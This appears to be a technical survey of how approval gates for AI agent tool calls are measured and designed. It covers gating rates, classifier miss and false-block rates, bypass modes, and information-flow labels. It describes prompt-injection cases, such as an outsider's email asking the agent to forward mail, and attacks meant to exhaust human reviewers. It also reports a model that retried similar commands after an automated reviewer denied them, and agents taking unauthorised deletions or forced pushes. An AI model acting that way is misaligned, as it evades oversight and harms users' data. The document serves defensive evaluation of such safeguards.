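*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because practitioners may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the boundary. People in that position may conclude that refusing accomplishes little.

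If reviewers have limited attention, a higher gating rate can make a gate less safe by lowering the share of harmful calls they catch. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued in the same consultation that reviewers should see only the higher-impact or more uncertain actions. Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down. An attacker who tried this by making an agent propose a hundred harmless calls before the harmful one would also raise the gating rate.

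*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises an OpenAI product that required users to confirm every tool call, and presents a gate that asks the user only when its data-flow rules cannot establish that a call is safe. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with prompt injections, the gate prevented all the targeted attacks and reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by just 2%. The result is limited to the benchmark's attacks, but it shows that a gate can hold fewer calls without letting more attacks succeed.

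### Allow rules and bypass modes

Users who tire of prompts can also remove the gate without changing the product's advertised policy. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% approve an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A rule that approves every command beginning with `python` also approves a program that deletes the user's files. The gate still checks each command against the rule, so mediation coverage can stay at 100% while the gate lets almost anything run.

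Users can also turn the prompts off. Among users, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A company could report that its gate holds every shell command by counting only sessions with prompts switched on. If a quarter of the commands come from bypass sessions, the rate across all sessions is at most 75%, and broad allow rules reduce it further. It could be lower still if people choose bypass mode for long tasks with many commands.

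A developer who tightens a gate has to check how users respond. If a new rule doubles the number of prompts and a tenth of users switch to bypass mode as a result, the gating rate rises among the remaining users, but those who switched lose their protection. An evaluator who counts only prompts will see the higher gating rate without knowing that some users are no longer protected.

### Raising the rate without stopping more harm

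The easiest way to raise a gating rate is to hold harmless calls. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 calls in the earlier example create empty folders, and Gate B, which had let them run, starts holding them for approval. It now stops 340 calls instead of 40, so its gating rate rises from 4% to 34%. The number of harmful calls that run is still 1.1. That number could increase if the extra prompts make users less careful with the other prompts.

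Narrowing the definition of a consequential call also raises the percentage, even if the gate stays the same, as in the earlier example of 20 calls.

The share of calls gated can also rise because the agent behaves worse. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers started models just after an automated reviewer had denied an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. The same gate would record more stops with Sol than with Astra if it blocked each of Sol's retries.

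A gating rate doesn't show whether a gate works, although companies sometimes offer it as evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by auto mode's classifier, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure supports neither half of that claim, because false blocks alone could produce it. In a test on its own employees' traffic, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of legitimate calls. If each call at Gusto had the same independent chance of a false block, about 10% of 26-call sessions would include a denial even if no call was harmful (1 − 0.996^26). To support the claim, someone would have to check how many of the denied calls were harmful.

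### How often agents ask for confirmation

OpenAI publishes a related figure for agents that operate a web browser. It trains them to pause and ask before certain actions, then measures how often they do so when its policy requires it. The result is a gating rate with a fixed denominator, namely test actions that need confirmation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) introduced the measure with 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and two later cards reported results for particular kinds of action:

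| Agent or model | All or general actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Small differences between the rows mean little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 90.8% for the version of Operator built on GPT-4o, slightly below the original 92%. OpenAI considers the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that developers who build on the model can write their own confirmation policy, so the 94% may not apply to their products.

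These figures are more informative than a gating rate with an undefined denominator. They show that the model usually asks the user when it should, and a low value would reveal a serious gap. But a model that asked before every click would score 100%, so the figures do not measure how often it interrupts the user needlessly. They also do not measure whether the user would notice a mistake. Because the model itself decides when to ask, a prompt injection that takes control of it might also keep it from asking, and tests on ordinary tasks cannot rule that out.

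OpenAI made a stronger claim for Operator. Without safeguards, the model made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were to some degree irreversible or potentially severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated medication reminder. OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If Operator asks for confirmation before 92% of mistaken actions, a 90% reduction requires users to refuse about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about. If users refused only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the reduction would be about 13%.

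Operator's users may well do better than the testers, since they know whom they meant to email, but some mistakes would still be hard to spot from the question alone. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. If it had selected the wrong emails, it would probably ask the same question, and the user would have to check the screen to notice.

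OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra measure harm directly. Researchers placed models in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or contacts, though every task had a safe solution. They ran the tests with and without a written policy on when to ask the user:

| | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
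| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate of harmful outcomes, mostly by reducing unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It changed Astra's overall rate only slightly. Astra also did less harm without the policy than Sol did with it, because Astra took fewer harmful actions to begin with. A confirmation rate would not have shown this difference, since it leaves out how often the agent proposes something harmful. The comparison measures what a buyer would want to know, but it does not separate the effect of users' refusals from the effect of the written policy on the model's own caution.

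### What the gating rate is good for

Any guarantee about all consequential calls requires full mediation coverage, which is the best argument for counting gated calls. If some of an agent's calls reach the network without a check, nobody can guarantee that it will never send data to a stranger. But full coverage isn't sufficient, as Gate A shows, and it doesn't require a high gating rate. Gate B also checks all 1,000 calls but stops only 40.

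A gate cannot catch more harmful calls than the total number of calls it stops. If an investigation finds that about 10 in every 1,000 calls are harmful and the gate stops only 4 in every 1,000, at least 6 harmful calls run. Given an independent estimate of how many calls are harmful, a very low gating rate can therefore prove that a gate is inadequate, but a high rate cannot prove that it is adequate.

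Requiring approval for every call also makes sense when the reviewer is careful and the calls are few. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who reads every prompt carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems. An accountant who approves three payments a day can check each invoice. Whether asking every time is justified then depends on how well the accountant checks, which a developer can test by planting errors.

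The rate is useful as an alarm because it is available immediately. Suppose Gate B handles 1,000 similar calls a day and normally stops about 40. If calls are independent, random variation will usually leave the daily count between roughly 28 and 52. A jump to 90 could mean that someone is attacking the agent, that a new version of the model takes more risks, or that the gate has started to block legitimate work. A fall to 5 could mean that a user has added a broad allow rule or that calls are bypassing the gate. Claude Code applies the same idea within a single session by returning control to the user after repeated denials.

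The alarm detects only changes that affect many calls. If Gate B could no longer detect harmful calls but still blocked legitimate ones at the same rate, its daily stops would fall from 40 to about 31. All 10 harmful calls would run each day, and the number of stops would still be within its normal range.

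## Measuring how often a gate errs on single calls

To find out whether a gate stops the right calls, evaluators have to run it on calls whose correct outcome they already know. The test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of legitimate calls from real use of the agent.
2. Collect harmful calls separately, from past incidents or by constructing them.
3. Label every call in both sets according to what the user authorised.
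4. Run the complete gate on each call, as it runs in the product, and record whether it stops the call.
5. Report the miss rate on the harmful calls and the false-positive rate on the legitimate ones, each with the number of calls and a confidence interval.

### Where the test calls come from

A random sample of traffic contains many legitimate calls but almost no harmful ones. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about 10, too few to estimate a miss rate. Developers of coding agents therefore collect the two groups separately. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. OpenAI tests the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, on internal traffic to see how often it approves acceptable actions, and on synthetic cases to see how often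 it denies overeager ones. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes how Cursor reduced about 12 hours of internal sessions to 6,122 labelled rows, then added synthetic cases such as reading secrets or touching production data.

The measured false-positive rate depends on which legitimate calls are in the test set. Cursor removed duplicates of common actions, which lets a small set cover more kinds of work. But safe commands that developers run all day then count only once, so an error on a rare command affects the measured rate more than it would in real use.

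A gate's approval and error rates depend on which calls are counted. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission to leave the sandbox, or 99.93% when actions that stayed inside the sandbox are also counted. The same denials make up 0.9% of the first group and 0.07% of the second. Anthropic's post does not specify whether its 10,000 calls include file reads and other calls that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the false-positive rate on the calls it judged would be twice the published figure.

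Harmful calls are harder to sample fairly. Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. Synthetic cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may be more obvious than real mistakes.

### Labelling calls by what the user authorised

The text of a call often isn't enough to label it as permitted or forbidden. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue while it holds a delegation but not after someone has revoked it. The paper's benchmark places each of 50 operations, with the same arguments, in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it, so a gate that always allows or always blocks gets half the contexts wrong.

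Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed unanimously on 186. Discussing the other 14 changed three of the majority labels. Evaluators should expect more disagreement on real sessions, which are messier than written scenarios.

Qwen3Guard, a model for detecting unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted requests in the benchmark's test set, but it also allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Refunds and file transfers are not unsafe content, so a content filter is unlikely to block them even when they are forbidden.

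*Shall We Approve?* uses paired tasks to test for hidden effects. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command, but in the twin the program that the command runs is harmless. When the agent ran without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When an approver read the whole dialogue without a report of the command's effects, this fell to 17.6%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins.

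Some evaluators use the user's own decision as the label. OpenAI, for example, measured how often its reviewer accepted requests that users had approved. These labels are easy to collect and reflect what users will tolerate, but users also approve harmful calls, as most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers did. If a gate stops a harmful call that a user had approved without reading it, this method counts the stop as a false block.

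### Running the whole gate

A gate consists of a model and the software that assembles the model's input, reads its answer and acts on it. Any of these steps can fail. Gomes and McPeak run their tests through the same loop that Cursor uses in production, including the classifier's inspection of files and any answers the software can't parse.

Jing and colleagues found that unreadable answers can make a gate look much better than it is. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to return its decision in a fixed structure along with the policy requirements and the evidence. None of the 80 forbidden requests ran, but the model had denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it found no usable decision. The same fault stopped most of the permitted requests, and only 10 of those 80 ran.

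The researchers then kept the prompt but forced the output into a valid format. All the decisions became readable, 71 permitted requests ran, and the forbidden ones still did not run. An evaluator who looked only at forbidden requests would have given both versions a perfect score. Evaluators should count unreadable answers separately from wrong judgements, because repairing the format fixes unreadable answers, while a wrong judgement may require a better model or policy.

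A model can also give different answers to the same input. Gomes and McPeak run cases repeatedly to look for what they call flapping, where the classifier might allow a call six times and block it four. A single run would score such a case as right or wrong by chance. Gomes and McPeak usually trace flapping to an underspecified policy or prompt.

Cursor also has to relabel its test set whenever it changes the policy, since it would otherwise grade the new classifier against the old rules. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Gomes and McPeak describe a careful procedure in their post but publish neither a miss rate nor a false-positive rate, so the classifier's accuracy is unknown.

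### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic publishes both error rates for auto mode as a whole and for each stage of its classifier. The first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err towards blocking. Calls it clears will run, while calls it flags go to the second stage, which reasons step by step about the same input and makes the final decision.

| | Real traffic (10,000 calls): falsely blocked | Real overeager actions (52): missed | Synthetic data leaks (1,000): missed |
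|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only calls that the first flagged, so it can release a call but cannot catch one the first stage missed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-positive rate and raise the miss rate.

The tradeoff is attractive because the second stage releases legitimate calls much more often than harmful ones. The first stage flags about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, and the second releases about 810 of those, or 95%. Among flagged harmful calls, the second stage releases about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks. Running the slower reasoning on fewer than a tenth of the legitimate calls also saves money.

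Developers can also combine reviewers so that a call runs only if every reviewer allows it. Jing and colleagues tried this on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies. On its own, a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request. Adding a second reviewer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, removed that error but also rejected 171 permitted requests that the first had allowed. A second reviewer can make a gate stricter or more lenient, depending on whether it can block calls or release them.

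### How precise the 17% is

A miss rate of 17% on 52 overeager actions corresponds to 9 misses. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended might well choose differently if the miss rate were 9% rather than 30%.

The intervals for the larger sets are much narrower, at about 4.4% to 7.3% for missed data leaks and 0.3% to 0.5% for false blocks. But they account only for sampling error, not for any differences between synthetic and real leaks. The more precise miss rate is therefore not necessarily the better guide to ordinary use, and Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number".

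Narrowing that interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 220 harmful actions. If one real call in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many would mean searching about 220,000 calls. Small samples also limit comparisons of false blocks. *Shall We Approve?* ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so it didn't test the gate that Anthropic ships. This version blocked 4 of the 102 safe twins (3.9%, Wilson interval 1.5% to 9.7%), while the study's own system blocked 1 (1.0%, interval 0.2% to 5.3%). The two intervals overlap considerably.

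The first-stage figure of 6.6% in Anthropic's test doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, since 3 of 52 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such a figure, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. More importantly, Anthropic used its set of real overeager actions to tune the first stage and to compare designs. A classifier tends to do better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%, and the interval doesn't account for this bias.

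### Misread consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed code changes. The agent decides to do this with a forced push, although the user never mentioned overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

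A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't prevent a miss if the classifier already identifies the command as dangerous. In that case, it has to determine what a statement of permission covers, and people disagree about that too. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

This is difficult because the user's messages lead the classifier to excuse some harmful calls but are also its only evidence that other calls are legitimate. When Anthropic removed those messages and left only the agent's tool calls, the miss rate fell to the lowest of any variant, presumably because the classifier could no longer misread what the user had permitted. But it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

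A test set of obviously malicious commands would reveal little about this weakness, because it would contain no user statements that the classifier could mistake for consent. This may be why the classifier missed a smaller share of the synthetic data leaks than of the real overeager actions, though the sets differ in other ways too.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench to test this kind of judgement. Its 128 prompts ask an agent to do one of four maintenance jobs: delete old branches of a code repository, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The researchers varied how explicit the request was, how many items it could cover and whether it concerned a low-risk or high-risk system. They fixed in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812"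 covers job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, even though both have the same ticket number.

The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode on the prompts in isolated containers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. It attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| | Gate stopped the action | Gate let it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Legitimate action | 22 | 89 | 111 |

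The gate missed 81.0% of the harmful actions (115 of 142) and falsely blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones (22 of 111). The 95% interval for the miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions, because several actions in one session often share the same mistake.

These results are far worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%. Part of the gap comes from 93 file edits inside the project that never reached the classifier, 51 of which were harmful. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 64 of 91 harmful ones, or 70.3%. The unchecked edits therefore account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the miss rates of 17% and 81%. The false-positive rate on the 160 judged actions is 31.9%, higher than the rate on all actions, because it excludes the 42 legitimate edits that the gate could not have blocked.

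How much the edits matter depends on the test environment, where the researchers kept the records of jobs, services and stored files inside the project directory. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the record instead. In most software projects, editing a text file doesn't delete anything in a live system, although some teams control their infrastructure this way. Of the 51 harmful edits, 49 came from the file-deletion tasks. Without those tasks, the gate missed 37 of 58 harmful actions, or 64%, which is still much more than 17%.

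The labels could also be wrong. Claude Opus graded the actions against the fixed lists, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues found that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%, but this is a mild test because it leaves the other 203 labels unchanged. Even if 12% of the labels on the 160 judged actions were wrong, and every error made an acceptable action look like a miss, the classifier's miss rate would still be about 63%.

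Most of the gap must therefore come from the requests. Anthropic's 52 actions arose by accident in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised items side by side. The classifier is poorly equipped to tell these apart because Anthropic withholds tool results from it. If the agent lists the jobs and picks one, the classifier receives the chosen name but not the list, so it cannot check whose job it is. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with the 17%.

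Still, AmPermBench seems to test situations that the gate was meant to handle. As an example of what auto mode would block, Anthropic's post describes an agent that deletes remote branches after a vague request to clean up old ones. On AmPermBench's branch tasks, the gate let 17 of 22 harmful actions run. The sample is small and the requests weren't identical to Anthropic's example, but they involved the same kind of mistake.

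The count of 22 false blocks is also inflated, because 13 came from the tasks about restarting services, where the agent often responded to a block by trying the restarts one at a time. Ji and colleagues tested each prompt once, in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

### Retesting on unseen attacks

One of those changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of its synthetic attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that it had never shared.

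On this held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure probably overstates the improvement slightly, because it includes attacks Anthropic had studied. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would have missed about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%).

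The held-out result is good evidence that Anthropic did more than memorise Apollo's examples. It also shows why a retest should include cases that the gate used to get right, since the new version got some of them wrong. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Nor does it give a new false-positive rate, so the new version may have caught more attacks by blocking more calls of every kind.

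In the opposite case, designers test a gate on the kinds of attack they built it to recognise. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a gate that searches a call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and then applies policy rules. The gate stopped all 48 attacks in the test and 6 of 500 benign calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. With only 48 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. A bigger problem is that six of the test's seven attack categories are also pattern categories in the gate. The test confirms that the patterns work as intended but gives little information about attacks that have no matching pattern, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the gate may miss.

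All six false blocks happened because an ordinary database query contained the word OR, which also appears in a common attack on databases. The false-positive rate could be far above 1.2% at a company whose agents write many such queries, and close to zero at one whose agents never use a database. A list of the causes of false blocks would help either company more than the average rate does.

### When most blocks are wrong

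The share of a gate's blocks that are correct depends on its miss rate, its false positive rate and how common harmful calls are (the base rate). Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, and the gate has the rates Anthropic measured, 17% misses and 0.4% false positives. On average, it blocks 8.3 of the harmful calls and about 40 of the 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about one in six of its blocks is correct.

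The result changes greatly with the base rate:

| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Harmful calls stopped | Legitimate calls stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 36 | 96% |

A gate may still be worth having even if five out of six of its blocks are mistaken. The gate in the second row prevents 8 of 10 harmful calls and stops one legitimate call in 250. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 8 calls would have done and how much a false block disrupts the task, which can be as little as one retry. However, users see only the blocks, and users who find that most are mistaken may switch the gate off, a risk that Jing and colleagues also raise.

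In this example, the first stage alone would stop 9.3 of the 10 harmful calls but also block about 850 legitimate ones, so only about one block in 90 would be correct. Adding the second stage releases about 810 of those legitimate calls but lets one more harmful call run.

The share of correct blocks is a poor way to detect misses. If a gate missed 9% of harmful calls, about 19% of its blocks would be correct, compared with about 15% if it missed 30%. A team reviewing 48 blocks could not tell these two miss rates apart, although the gate would let more than three times as many harmful calls run at the higher rate.

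Test sets with many harmful calls can also make a gate's blocks look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary work. In AmPermBench, more than half of the actions were harmful, so 27 of the gate's 49 blocks (55%) were correct. If 10 in 10,000 calls were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the gate would block about 2 harmful calls and 1,980 legitimate ones, so about one block in 1,000 would be correct.

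## How taint tracking and information-flow control decide what to block

Taint tracking marks untrusted data and everything derived from it. Information-flow control adds labels for secrecy and checks both kinds of label against a fixed policy before each call runs. The same labels and policy always produce the same decision, whether or not an untrusted email contains an attack. A classifier instead estimates whether a call is harmful, and an attacker may be able to change that estimate by rewording the attack.

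### Labels and joins

Costa and colleagues attach two labels to each piece of data. The trust label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it, as with the body of an email or a public web page. The secrecy label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a more precise version lists the people who may read the data, such as the sender and recipients of an email.

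When the agent derives something new from two sources, the software gives the result the join of their labels, written ⊔. If the sources have trust labels *t*₁ and *t*₂ and sets of readers *R*₁ and *R*₂, then:

- (*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (*t*₁ ⊔ *t*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)
- T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U

Adding a source can make an output's label stricter but never looser. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.

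In an ordinary program, it is possible to track which variables affect a result. A language model reads the whole conversation at once, and nobody can reliably tell which sentences determined its output. The basic design of Costa and colleagues therefore treats every sentence as if it had affected the output. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start as trusted and public. Each tool result adds its own label to the conversation, and any call the model requests gets the join, or combination, of all the labels so far.

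### Two policies

Costa and colleagues state two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues call trusted action and permitted flow:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call runs only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted: *t*_call ⊔ *t*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *t*ₙ = T, where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the trust labels of the arguments.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data to a set of recipients *P* runs only if all of them may read the data: *P* ⊆ *R*_data.

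The first policy prevents planted instructions from influencing a call. The second lets an attacker influence a call but limits the damage by restricting the data to people who could already read it.

A developer can require both policies for a tool or accept either. In their tests on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues require a trusted decision for payments, password changes and hotel bookings. They require both policies for adding participants to a calendar event, which changes the event and discloses it to new people. For emails and chat messages, either policy is enough. This provides what security researchers call robust declassification: private data can reach a new reader only when the decision to send it was trusted, so an attacker cannot trigger the disclosure.

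### The email summary, label by label

Suppose Nina asks her agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to Omar, her manager. The agent finds two emails, one from Tom and one from Eva, both of whom copied Omar in. With the basic design, the labels develop as follows:

| Data or call | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's request | T | Everyone |
| Tom's email | U | Nina, Omar, Tom |
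| Eva's email | U | Nina, Omar, Eva |
| Conversation after both emails | U | Nina, Omar |
| Call that sends Omar the summary | U | Nina, Omar |

The trusted-action policy blocks the last call because the model had read untrusted emails before requesting it. This is a false block, since Nina asked for exactly this message. The permitted-flow policy allows the call because Omar may read everything that went into the summary. If a call has to satisfy only one of the two policies, the message is sent.

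An outsider could also send Nina an email that mentions the project and tells the agent to forward him the top email in her mailbox. Only he and Nina may read his email, so the join leaves Nina as the only permitted reader of the conversation. Any call that sends something to the outsider then fails both policies, and the gate blocks it.

The call that sends Omar the summary now fails both policies too. Anyone who can get an email about the project into Nina's inbox can therefore block the agent from sending the summary until she approves the call. The attacker gains no data, but legitimate work stops.

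Allowing a call that satisfies either policy also leaves a gap. If Tom's email told the agent to message Omar that the project was cancelled, the message would satisfy the permitted-flow policy, because Omar may read everything in the conversation. Nobody would learn a secret, but Omar would receive a false message in Nina's name. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of outcome in their tests, where an injection can get a chat message sent if everyone in the channel may read its contents. They do extend the permitted-flow policy to check for untrusted links, because a link can carry data to an attacker's website.

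### A leak without an attacker

The same calculation can catch a leak when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the gate will not let it reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

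A classifier might also catch this leak, but it would have to infer from the text that the sales figures were confidential, while the label rule uses only the address lines. But the agent now also needs approval to answer Priya, even just to thank her for her own figures, because her name dropped out of the set when the agent read Marco's email.

Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel handles such cases by asking the user. The gate looks up the channel's members at the time of the call. It allows the post if the decision to post was trusted or if every member may read the content. Otherwise it lists the members who would gain access and lets the user decide. The list gives the user more relevant information than a prompt showing only the text of the call.

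### Why labels spread

A conversation's label can only get stricter, so by the end of a long session the agent can usually do little on its own. Zhong and colleagues call this label creep, a familiar problem in information-flow control for ordinary software.

Suppose an agent reads and answers 20 emails one at a time, each from a different outside sender who wrote only to Alex. After the first email, the permitted readers are Alex and the first sender, so the first reply can go out. After the second, Alex is the only permitted reader. The other 19 replies fail both policies, even if each one uses only the email it answers, so the gate would hold 95% of the replies even though there was no attack.

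A separate conversation for each email would solve the problem here, but not for a task that needs information from several emails. Finer labels help in other cases. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an email's subject and content could be labeled untrusted and the sender's address trusted, because the address has to follow a strict format. An agent that only needs to list who sent emails today could then stay in a trusted context.

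How far taint spreads also depends on what the model reads. In one AgentDojo task, the user had named the chat channel, but the model fetched the list of channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so fetching it made the conversation untrusted. Two models behind an identical gate can therefore have different false-positive rates, so an evaluator can't attribute the rate to the policy alone.

### Hiding data in variables

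The main remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the model that plans the agent's tool calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to this content through variables, names that stand for text it cannot see.

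Costa and colleagues build on this pattern in a system called FIDES. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the conversation's label. If showing a part would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES hides it from the planning model by storing it in a variable, together with its label. Other parts stay visible, so the model can read a trusted date next to a hidden email body.

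With this design, Nina's task takes a different course:

1. The agent calls the tool for reading emails. FIDES stores the bodies in variables, and the conversation stays trusted.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variables. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the joined label of the emails.
3. The planning model requests a call that sends the contents of the summary variable to Omar.
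4. FIDES checks the policy, replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends the email.

The decision to send and Omar's address both came from Nina's request, so both are trusted. Only the message body is untrusted. The gate lets the call run if the trusted-action policy requires only the decision and the recipient to be trusted, but not if it requires every argument to be. Costa and colleagues check only the decision in their tests.

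This also removes the outsider's ability to stop the summary. The quarantined model may read his email, but the email did not influence the decision to write to Omar. The outsider can still affect what Omar reads, though, because he could use his email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary or to report that the project is on schedule. A stricter policy on arguments would prevent this but would again block the legitimate summary.

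### Tasks that depend on the data

Hiding data works only if the planning model can choose its calls without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues divide tasks on this basis. For a task *t*, let *D* be the set of possible states of the data and ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) the set of call sequences, each with a final response, that solve the task when the data is in state *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

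⋂_{*d* ∈ *D*} ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅

If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent makes the same two calls whatever the emails contain. Summarising them first is also data-independent if the agent can call a quarantined model. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent, because the agent must learn something from the emails before choosing the next call.

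Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into these groups by hand:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, variables are enough | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

These percentages correspond to about 20 data-dependent tasks out of 97. A gate's average result on the benchmark therefore depends heavily on the share of data-dependent tasks, which may be much larger at a company whose agents mostly process invoices or follow written instructions.

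Security and autonomy conflict only in data-dependent tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. An attacker who planted an instruction in the same file would ask for the same kind of action, and the labels cannot distinguish the two instructions because both come from the same untrusted source. Zhong and colleagues give a milder example: a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The web page has to influence the purchase, so their system asks the user to confirm it.

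The gate can block calls even in a data-independent task. If the planning model opens a variable that it could have passed along unread, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the gate blocks later calls that it would otherwise have allowed.

### Letting untrusted data influence the plan

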